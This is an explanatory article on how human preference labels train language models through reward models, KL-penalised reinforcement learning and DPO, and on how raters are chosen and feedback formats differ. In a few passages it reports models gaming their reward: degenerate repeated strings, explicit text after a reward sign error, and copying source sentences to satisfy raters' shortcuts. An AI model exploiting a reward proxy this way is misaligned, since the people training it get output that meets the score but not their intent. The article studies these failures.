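# Collecting human feedback for language models: what raters are asked to judge and how it shapes the model

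## How a rater's judgement changes a model

Developers first train a large language model to predict how a text continues, using a vast body of writing, mostly from the web. After this stage, the model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had completed only this stage, supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

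Much of that further training relies on human judgement. Developers pay people to read a prompt (what a user writes) and two or more of the model's responses to it, and pick the response they think is better. These raters, also called annotators, labelers, contractors or crowdworkers, work from written rater instructions, which describe what to look for. The developer collects thousands of these choices and adjusts the model until it tends to produce the sort of response that raters picked. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

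The technique is older than chatbots. Lambert's main reference point for it is a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared clips of programs learning to play Atari games, and the programs learned from a reward fitted to those choices. At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a version of GPT-2, small by later standards, to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the technique to general instructions with InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. OpenAI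 said that it trained ChatGPT by the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

### From the screen to a stored record

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses as an example a real comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source, since political positions change. The rater preferred GPT-4's response.

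The training record contains the prompt, the two answers and which one the rater chose, but not the reason for the choice. The rater may have known that Zuma had left office, thought the longer answer looked more careful, or found the advice to check polite.

Why ask for a choice at all, when a rater could write the ideal answer? Liu and colleagues point out that good written answers are slow and expensive to collect, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct version to copy. Comparing is easier. In practice developers have used both. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and went through three steps:

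1. Contractors wrote model answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts. The step is known as supervised fine-tuning, and it produces the starting model for what follows.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The developers broke every ranking into pairs and fitted a reward model to them.
3. The model practised on 31,000 further prompts with no human labels at all, and the reward model scored its attempts.

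### From labels to a score

A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. Developers usually make one from a language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that yields a score. Nobody tells it what score any response deserves, because no rater gave one. The scores have to come out of the choices, and the standard bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

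P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give A an even chance of winning. A wins 73% of the time if its score is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and about 95% if it is higher by 3.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. This means scores can be used to rank responses to the same prompt, but not to tell whether any of them is good. The formula also doesn't distinguish between kinds of disagreement. A win rate of 73% could come from raters who were all a little unsure, or from a firm majority and an equally firm minority.

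Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. For each pair the developers compute a loss, a penalty for poor prediction:

loss = −log P(winner beats loser)

Suppose the reward model already scores the Ramaphosa answer, which the rater chose, 1 point above the Zuma answer. It then gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. In both cases, training adjusts the parameters to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. The push on the gap between the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer, so it is nearly three times as strong in the second case. Labels the model gave a low probability therefore change it most, which is useful when the rater noticed a difference that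 the scores didn't reflect, but harmful when the rater misclicked.

A reward model can learn little from one comparison. The Ramaphosa answer was more accurate, but it was also longer and more hedged, and any of these features could explain the rater's choice. Other comparisons have to separate them, such as pairs in which the short answer is right and the long one is wrong. If the dataset has few such pairs, or if raters favour the long answer in those too, the reward model will score longer answers higher even when they are no better.

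### From the score to the model's behaviour

In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. No person reads these responses during this step. Ziegler and colleagues scored two million responses with a reward model trained on at most 60,000 human labels.

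So the score has to stand in for the rater, and it does this reliably only for text resembling what raters have compared. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model towards a positive-sentiment score and nothing else, it produced strings along the lines of "easily easily easily!". To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In symbols, with π for the model in training and π₀ for the starting model, the aim is to maximise

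E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response written by the model in training, and E is an average over both. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model π differs from the starting model π₀. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the new model's own responses. The number β sets how heavily training penalises that difference, so a large β keeps the model close to π₀ and a small one lets it move further away to raise its score.

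This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

new probability of y = original probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) just rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model could give only two responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores the better one 1 point higher, so that raters would choose it 73% of the time.

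| β | Better response starts at 20% | Better response starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 99% |

If the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses, the optimal trained model with β at 1 reproduces the raters' split between them. A smaller β exaggerates the split, so the model can end up almost always giving a response that more than a quarter of judgements went against. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts, with scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1 between two responses' scores multiplies their relative odds by about 22,000. Actual training stops short of the optimum. In a test where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum, their models were still well below it after two million responses. Training still pushes the model in that direction,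 so a mild, consistent preference in the labels can become a strong one in the model.

The formula also includes each response's original probability, so this kind of training reweights responses the starting model could already produce. A response with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards.

Rafailov and colleagues also showed that the separate reward model is optional. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the solution to express the score in terms of the language model itself: r(x, y) equals β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so that term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is the same as before, except that the score gap becomes β times the difference between the winner's log-ratio and the loser's. Minimising this loss on the stored comparisons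 raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. In their tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue. Later comparisons that Lambert reviews put reinforcement learning slightly ahead, though he considers the data and the initial model far more important than the choice of algorithm. He also notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, the loser's more than the winner's, and that where the freed probability goes is poorly understood.

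### Where the instructions enter

The training data does not include the rater instructions. For each judgement, Ziegler and colleagues stored only the input, four candidate continuations and the number of the one chosen. Their reward model took in a prompt and a response. DPO uses the same kind of record. The instructions can therefore change the model only by changing which response a rater picks. If two companies wrote opposite instructions but their raters made identical choices on identical pairs, the two sets of training data would be the same. A rule also has no effect if no pair in the dataset tests it, however clearly the developer worded it.

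An accident at OpenAI shows that instructions to raters can reach a model through the raters' choices. Raters on the cheerful-continuation task were told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it. Then a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, while the model remained under pressure to write natural prose. The model soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening, and the researchers, who were asleep, found out when the run had finished. Nobody had given the model the rule directly. The reward model had learned it from the raters' choices, strongly enough that the reversed reward favored the forbidden text. This was a single unplanned run with no comparison group, so it doesn't show how faithfully instructions carry over in general.

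For the summarisation tasks in the same paper, the instructions told raters to mark down summaries containing information absent from the source, but did not mention copying. The trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% and 84% to 16% respectively. Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, so training a model to be accurate would encourage it to copy. But that does not explain why raters preferred the copies to human summaries, and the researchers suspected that some raters were checking for copied text because it was a quick way to work. If so, the model learned the raters' shortcut because the labels reflected that shortcut rather than the researchers' idea of a good summary.

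Developers can also influence a model by means other than raters' choices. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labelled, and acknowledged that the written instructions "do not completely define the task". They relied largely on the penalty term to keep the text coherent, and their training code gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote sample answers that shaped the starting model. But comparisons can convey what the developer wants only through the choices somebody makes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and do not claim that it is aligned to human values in general.

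Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observed in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that finished chatbots were heavily tested, but the reward models used to train them, which introduce the values, had rarely been released or rigorously evaluated.

### What people still judge in 2026

Language models are now trained on other signals as well as human comparisons. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, and reinforcement learning on such checks has taken a growing share of training. Elsewhere, many raters have been replaced by AI feedback, in which a language model compares the responses. Lambert, writing in September 2026, reports that most of the popular open datasets for DPO and similar methods are synthetic. Some are built without a judge. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took the winning responses from a large model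 and the losing ones from a much smaller model of the same family.

On his account, preference training still handles the qualities that are hard to check, such as style, warmth and format, which people recognise more easily than they can specify. DeepSeek R1 is known for learning from checkable problems, but its final training stage mixed those problems with reward models for general preferences. People also still judge finished models, as on Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous responses side by side. It is hard to establish how many of the labels behind the leading commercial models still come from people, because the developers do not publish full details of the training.

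## Deciding whose standard the raters apply, and who they should be

Before recruiting raters, a developer has to decide what their choices represent. A choice could be a guess at what the developer would have chosen, a piece of evidence, or something closer to a vote. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls these roles extension, evidence and authority, and argues that developers rarely state which one they intend.

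The choice matters most when raters disagree. Suppose a user wants a joke for a colleague's retirement party and the model offers two, one about him forgetting which grandchildren are his and one about his terrible parking. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer the memory joke and 40 prefer the parking joke. How the developer should treat the minority's preference depends on why it collected the ratings.

### The same joke under three roles

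Under extension, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case themselves. The developer recruits people likely to reproduce its own judgements, asks them something like "Which joke better fits company policy?", and checks their answers against ones its researchers have already given. It can drop raters who keep disagreeing with the researchers. If raters split 60–40, the policy may be unclear or many raters may have misread it. The researchers then read the jokes and decide, and they can side with the minority.

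When raters' judgments serve as evidence, the raters know something the designers don't, so their disagreement gives the designers a reason to change their minds. Sometimes the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether jokes about memory loss hurt people who live with dementia. The developer should then ask people with relevant knowledge, perhaps carers, what they think. Agreement between them is a sensible check, and a majority can be more reliable than any single rater. If each rater is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. The majority can lose this advantage if the raters share a blind spot, which is one reason Coyne recommends a diverse group for such questions, including people who would be harmed.

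The evidence can also concern what a community thinks. The developer then needs either a sample that resembles the community or people who are good at judging its views, and should expect disagreement. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen people prefer the memory joke, the share in the whole population is probably between 50% and 70%. The wording of the question also matters. A 60–40 split on "Would most people find this offensive?" shows what people guess about public opinion, and the share who would take offence themselves could be quite different.

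When raters have authority, their choice binds the developer because they represent the people the system will affect, whether or not they have special knowledge. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. The developer has to select them randomly or representatively and agree in advance to follow their decision. Suppose it asks them, "Should the assistant be willing to tell this joke?" Under majority rule, the developer has to accept the result of a 60–40 vote even if its researchers dislike it. Coyne treats majority rule as a starting point that still needs a moral defence. It is easier to defend when the losing side can expect to win on other questions. If older people lose every vote on jokes about old age, the developer has to consider whether their votes should count for more.

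Recording the split does not by itself preserve it in the model. If the developer stores only the majority's choice, the reward model learns from what looks like a unanimous result. If the developer stores all 100 choices, training with a small β still exaggerates the split. With β at 0.1, a model that started out equally likely to tell either joke would tell the memory joke 98% of the time if training reached its optimum. A developer who wants the other 40 people's view to affect behaviour needs another step, such as training separate reward models for different groups.

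### One written standard, or the rater's own

Researchers who build datasets for detecting hate speech faced a similar choice before chatbots were common. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive instructions, which tell raters to apply one written standard, from descriptive ones, which ask for the rater's own view. A social media company needs prescriptive instructions to train a filter that enforces its content policy, while a researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech differ needs descriptive ones.

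They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts, with 60 people split at random into three groups of 20:

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% |

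Asking about "criteria" made no difference by itself. People given only a short definition disagreed about as much as people asked for their feelings, and largely over the same posts. A developer whose only instruction is "choose the more harmless answer" is therefore probably collecting personal opinions, even if it didn't intend to. The experiment was small and covered one subject. High agreement also shows only that raters applied the same standard, which could be a bad one.

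Extension calls for prescriptive instructions. Descriptive instructions suit a survey of community views and can also suit authority. Prescriptive guidelines never cover every case, so raters use their own judgement in the gaps, but outsiders can at least read a written standard and object to it. Descriptive instructions make it hard to tell a real difference of belief from a careless answer. If the aim is to represent a population, they also require many raters per item, which Röttger and colleagues estimate at dozens or even hundreds.

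### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose their raters

For InstructGPT, OpenAI mostly wanted raters to apply the researchers' own standard. It hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, in which candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model responses and wrote their own answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers did the same flagging and ranking and checked how often candidates agreed with them. They set soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on both tasks and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, then used their judgement to make the final selection. During the work, they answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

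Nineteen of the contractors later answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or over, and roughly nine in ten had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. If the contractors' job was to reproduce OpenAI's judgements, their backgrounds matter only to the extent that they affected how well the contractors did it. Such an unrepresentative group would be a serious fault in a survey of what users or the public want.

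One part of the screening doesn't fit extension well. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech about, and tried to cover a broad range. Coyne points out that this treats raters as sources of knowledge the researchers lack, while the agreement test favours people who already think as the researchers do. He also argues that telling raters to check that responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves them unsure whose understanding of those words to use. That criticism is a little harsh when applied to the final evaluations, because OpenAI defined all three words with examples in its instructions for them. But in the same instructions, it told raters to settle borderline cases by asking which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which relies on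 the rater's own taste.

Anthropic took a looser approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote that they did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless" and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit, though they did tell them that "lying isn't helpful". They invited workers in the United States with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later hired others through Upwork. They selected workers by reading samples of their conversations with the model, rather than by testing agreement, and kept those whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be better judges of the answers.

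Anthropic's researchers did not test that guess directly. When they later compared labels on about 320 pairs, they and the crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That is a poor result if the workers were meant to extend the researchers' own judgment. If Anthropic wanted independent evidence, the result is harder to interpret, because the workers might have noticed things the researchers missed. In at least one respect the workers noticed less, since they often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work.

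Coyne classes the project as evidence, partly because Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". But when they set out to vet their Mechanical Turk workers, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. If researchers leave a word undefined, the people who do most of the labelling decide what it means, and here those people were a few prolific Americans whose writing the researchers liked. Nobody has trained the same model on labels from both kinds of recruitment, so we can't say how much of the difference between the two companies' assistants came from how they recruited raters.

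### Recording how people differ

Two later projects set out to record disagreement. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. Participants described themselves and their values, then talked with 21 language models about topics they chose, including ones that people in their community would disagree about. They scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines about what made a response good. Two of the samples, from Britain and the United States, roughly matched their country's census by age, ethnicity and gender.

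Participants mostly agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided over whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and answers spread widely on both sides. The ranking of models also depended on who was asked. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among people born in Africa. Some of this variation may be noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave unstable rankings. But differences persisted even when people asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

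They also simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. When only men chose, women and non-binary people tended to get a model they liked less. Compared with representative groups of 100, groups of 100 white participants in the American sample picked models that did slightly better for the population on average, but worse for people who weren't white. No model was the first choice of a majority. When shown alongside three random rivals, the most popular one came first for at most 45% of Americans.

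A second project, at Meta, found that even a perfectly representative panel can't express its differences if the model's answers don't reflect them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but raters can't show that difference if the model offers only secular answers.

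Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. The researchers scored the choices on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. People's scores varied widely in every country, although some variation would appear by chance because each score averages a small number of choices. The 21 models tested on the same prompts varied much less. In English, nearly all their scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, and only 41% of the human scores were at or above the models' lowest scores on both scales.

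To get more varied responses, the researchers asked one model to write four together that "represent diverse values", instead of sampling four separately. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%. In a training test, models fine-tuned on the varied sets learned to favour a chosen value, beating the original model about 70–90% of the time. Models trained on separately sampled sets barely changed. Because a language model supplied the labels, the test shows that varied options make preferences easier to learn, but it doesn't show that the models learned what real people wanted.

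Zhang and colleagues then used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement over identical options, whereas in PRISM each participant wrote their own prompts. Ten is still a small sample for measuring opinion on any single item. A 6–4 split among ten randomly chosen people is compatible with a population share anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

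Two studies of these datasets suggest that recruiting varied raters doesn't guarantee a model that serves them equally. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on each dataset with standard DPO and found that it tended to fit the choices of under-represented education groups less well, a gap that the overall average concealed. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) found that reward models trained on Community Alignment did markedly worse on unseen comparisons from people with secondary education or less. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second recruitment wave intended to bring in less educated raters. On PRISM, reward models relied heavily on the writing style of particular language models. They favoured the styles of models that people liked overall, so they did poorly when someone preferred an unpopular model.

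### Giving different questions to different people

Coyne's main recommendation is to stop asking one group of raters for one overall verdict. A response can be accurate, offensive, cheerful and politically loaded at once, and these qualities should not all be judged by the same standard. He would ask people with relevant knowledge whether a medication dose is correct, and ask the community whether repeating an offensive song lyric is acceptable. The company could decide whether its assistant sounds excited or neutral, since it has a legitimate interest in its product's tone. For political controversies he favours authority. For example, who won the 2020 American election is a matter of fact, but he thinks the public should have a say in whether a model answers that question or declines.

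Separating the questions would also prevent some contradictions, such as a company treating raters as the public's representatives and then removing those who disagree with its researchers. If the company advertises public input while keeping the power to remove raters, it appears to share responsibility for the model's behaviour without giving up control. Under extension, the company is at least clearly responsible. Authority is also hard to find in practice. One of Coyne's examples is jury learning, a 2022 method that predicts how a chosen mix of people would label a comment, but the practitioner picks the mix and so keeps much of the power.

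An obvious objection is that judging each quality separately takes more work, since each needs its own raters, instructions and checks, and possibly its own reward model. Coyne accepts that the extra work would outweigh the benefit at some point, but notes that developers already do some of it. Bai and colleagues, for instance, collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately. Coyne also cites research in which labels for separate aspects worked better than overall labels.

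Combining the answers is harder. Suppose a reward model for offensiveness scores the memory joke 0.4 points below the parking joke, and one for humour scores it 0.5 points above. With equal weights, the memory joke scores 0.1 higher overall, but if offensiveness counts one and a half times as much, it scores 0.1 lower. Coyne replies that any single reward already contains hidden weights of this kind, and that developers can also ask whether setting the weights calls for extension, evidence or authority. That is fair, but someone still has to set the weights before training can begin. Unless the developer hands over that decision too, its own preferences will determine how much everyone else's judgements count.

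## Choosing between comparisons, rankings, scores and other forms of answer

After choosing its raters, a developer has to decide what form their answers will take. Raters usually pick the better of two responses, but they can also rank several, score them, give a thumbs up or down, mark individual sentences or rewrite an answer. These forms differ in how much work they take, how much information they capture and which loss functions can use them. Two forms can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of responses.

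### Picking the better of two

The developer can use pairwise comparisons directly with the Bradley–Terry loss or DPO. For each comparison, the rater has to read two responses, but the choice carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes/no answer when both answers are equally likely.

A rater who compares two responses doesn't need a scale. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) gives the example of a poem about roses and a lake in the style of Shakespeare. Saying which of two such poems you prefer is much easier than deciding whether one deserves 5 or 6 out of 7.

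A choice between two responses doesn't record how much better the preferred one was or whether either was any good. Meta reported in *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on its open chat models, that both responses were unsafe in 35% of its safety comparisons, so even the preferred response was one Meta didn't want.

### Ranking several responses

To speed up collection for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had OpenAI's contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairwise comparisons, but it contains less information than 36 independent comparisons, which can carry up to 36 bits. Nine responses have 9! = 362,880 possible orders, so the ranking carries at most log₂(362,880), or about 18.5 bits.

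| Responses ranked | Pairs | Possible orders | Most bits | Most bits per response read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 18.5 | 2.1 |

A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs but less than 36 bits of information, because the pairs are not independent. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, it follows that A is above C. The eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking therefore determine the other 28. A single mistake can also affect several pairs, so if a rater accidentally puts the best response last, all eight pairs that include it are wrong.

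This caused trouble in training. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. With nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model was effectively training on it eight times. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging the loss over them:

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum of log P(winner beats loser)

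The reward model then had to process each response only once, and it predicted unseen choices much better. Lambert also covers losses that treat a ranking as a whole. The best known, the Plackett–Luce model, multiplies the chance that the top response beats all the others by the chance that the second beats all those below it, and so on. For three responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the order from highest to lowest score has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49, and the loss is 0.72.

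Rankings give more information per response than comparisons, but they cover fewer prompts. A rater who reads 18 responses can rank two sets of nine, which gives up to 37 bits of information on two prompts. The same rater could instead make nine comparisons, which give up to 9 bits on nine prompts. Meta chose comparisons for Llama 2 mainly because it wanted as many different prompts as possible. Even a ranking doesn't show how much better one response is than the next. The first two may be almost equally good and the third useless.

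### Recording how much better

To recover some of that distance, Llama 2's raters picked a winner and then said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or they were unsure). That gives eight possible answers, or up to three bits, for almost no extra reading. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss ignores the strength, so Meta subtracted a margin, m, from the gap between the scores:

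loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser) − m)))]

Take a pair in which the reward model scores the winner 1 point higher. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1, the formula treats the two scores as level, and the loss rises to 0.69. The winner has to be 2 points ahead before the loss falls back to 0.31. Meta tried two sets of margins, with these effects on a pair whose score gap is 1:

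| Rater's label | Small margin | Loss | Large margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 0.69 | 3 | 2.13 |
| Better | 2/3 | 0.54 | 2 | 1.31 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |

The benefit was small. On unseen helpfulness comparisons, the reward model agreed with raters 62.5% of the time without margins, 63.0% with small ones and 62.9% with large ones. Large margins helped most on pairs with a "significantly better" response, raising accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7%, but slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs. They also pushed scores towards two extremes, which Meta warned could affect reinforcement learning. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that it had dropped the margin because the gains shrank as the data grew. Lambert says margins are not standard practice.

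Another option is to give strong preferences more weight. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia multiplied the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". If the preferred response scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31, 0.63 or 0.94, depending on the strength. This is like including a stronger preference two or three times in the data, and it doesn't require a minimum gap between the two scores.

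Both methods need raters to mean the same thing by "much better". Nvidia's instructions reserved "slightly better" for pairs of responses that were equally correct and followed the prompt equally well, and "much better" for large differences, such as one correct answer and one wrong one. If two responses were otherwise tied, raters had to prefer the shorter one.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgments of which of two preferences is stronger, rather than ratings of strength on a fixed scale. In its tests, a language model made these judgments instead of people. The paper also shows that accuracy depends on how preference strength is converted into a numerical margin. DPO predicted 64.0% of preferences correctly with suitably scaled margins from existing quality scores. With unscaled margins from the same scores, it predicted 61.3% correctly, about the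 same as with a fixed margin of 1 for every pair (61.5%).

Many developers use the strength of a preference only to decide which comparisons to keep. Llama 3's developers trained on pairs marked "better" or "significantly better" and discarded the rest. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build language models, quotes Bai and colleagues describing a similar approach at Anthropic in 2022, where they dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the others equally. Discarding close pairs removes a lot of noise, since Llama 2's final reward model predicted only about 55% of the "negligibly better" choices, which is close to chance. But raters used that label much more often as the Llama 2 models improved, so a developer who always discards close pairs may lose more data when the remaining differences between responses are subtle.

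### Allowing ties

Bansal and colleagues let raters call two responses equal. Nvidia required raters to pick the better one, because it wanted to stop them from staying neutral and make them look harder at small differences. They could decline only by choosing "Neither response is valid", which was for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless. Forcing a choice can reveal a slight preference, but raters who have no preference may pick at random.

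Developers who collect ties often throw them away, as Bansal and colleagues did, because the ordinary loss needs a winner. They could instead count a tie as half a win for each response:

loss = −½ log P(A beats B) − ½ log P(B beats A)

If a tie counts as half a win for each answer, the reward model's loss on the pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. It rises to 0.81 with a gap of 1 and to 1.55 with a gap of 3. Suppose raters see no difference between a plain answer and the same answer opening with a compliment. Training on that tie would discourage the reward model from scoring compliments higher, while discarding it would remove the only evidence the pair provides.

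### Scoring one response at a time

In a rating task, the rater reads one response and gives it a score, perhaps from 1 to 7. The developer then trains the reward model to predict the score from the prompt and response. The usual loss is the squared error, so if a rater gives a response 3 and the model predicts 2.4, the loss is 0.6² = 0.36.

Scoring takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair when each prompt has several responses. For example, five responses need five scores but ten pairwise comparisons. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 scores from GPT-3.5 (about 0.6 cents each) and $600 for 46,500 comparisons (about 1.3 cents each). They asked for each comparison in both orders in case the model favoured one position. They also paid people on Mechanical Turk $18 an hour, and 4,000 scores and 2,000 comparisons cost about $1,000 in total.

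A score can be meaningful by itself, so it is useful for choosing which responses are good enough to keep as training examples. In Nvidia's data, 4 meant perfectly helpful and 0 meant not helpful at all, and models trained on these scores usually predicted scores in the same range. But Nvidia's best model trained on comparisons gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard test, with no fixed cut-off between good and bad answers.

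Scores are often too coarse to separate similar responses. Bansal and colleagues' human raters scored about 80% of responses above 4 out of 7, and gave many a 7. As a result, 41% of pairs had tied scores, while raters who compared the responses directly called 31% of pairs equal. People can also use the same scale differently, so one person's 5 may be another's 6. A comparison avoids this problem because the same person judges both responses.

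### When scores and choices contradict each other

If raters had a fixed opinion of every response, the response they scored higher would usually also win a direct comparison. To test this, Bansal and colleagues took 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Thirteen people scored responses one at a time, and another 13 compared the pairs. Four people judged each response or pair, and the researchers combined three of their judgements.

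| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Scores and choices favoured the same response | 27.3% |
| Both found the responses equal | 13.3% |
| One found them equal and the other found a winner | 45.0% |
| Scores and choices favoured opposite responses | 14.2% |

The paper's headline result is that the two forms disagree about 60% of the time. Most of these disagreements involve a tie on one side, and outright contradictions were much rarer. Still, agreement was poor. The two sets of judgements matched on 41% of pairs, when unrelated judgements with the same overall shares of wins and ties would have matched on about 33% by chance.

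Some of the mismatch is probably disagreement between people, since different raters did the two tasks. The study didn't have two separate groups do the same task, so it can't show how much the form of answer contributed. GPT-3.5 did both tasks on about 42,000 pairs, which removes the difference between people. Its scores and choices did not match on 58% of pairs, again mostly because of ties, and favoured opposite responses on 9%.

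Psychologists call this kind of switch a preference reversal. One explanation is that some qualities are easy to judge alone, while others become clear only beside an alternative. Suppose someone asks for a packing list for a week abroad. One response has eight neatly arranged items. The other has fifteen, including a passport and a phone charger that are missing from the first, but it contains two spelling mistakes. A rater who sees only the first list may miss the omissions and give it a 6, while a rater who sees only the second may notice the spelling mistakes and give it a 5. A rater who sees both can easily tell that the first lacks a passport, and prefers the second.

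In a further test, Bansal and colleagues collected scores for two responses shown together. The preferences implied by these scores did not match those implied by the original, separate scores on 58% of the 500 pairs. This suggests that seeing the alternative can change a judgement even when the answer is still a number, though random disagreement could again explain part of the mismatch.

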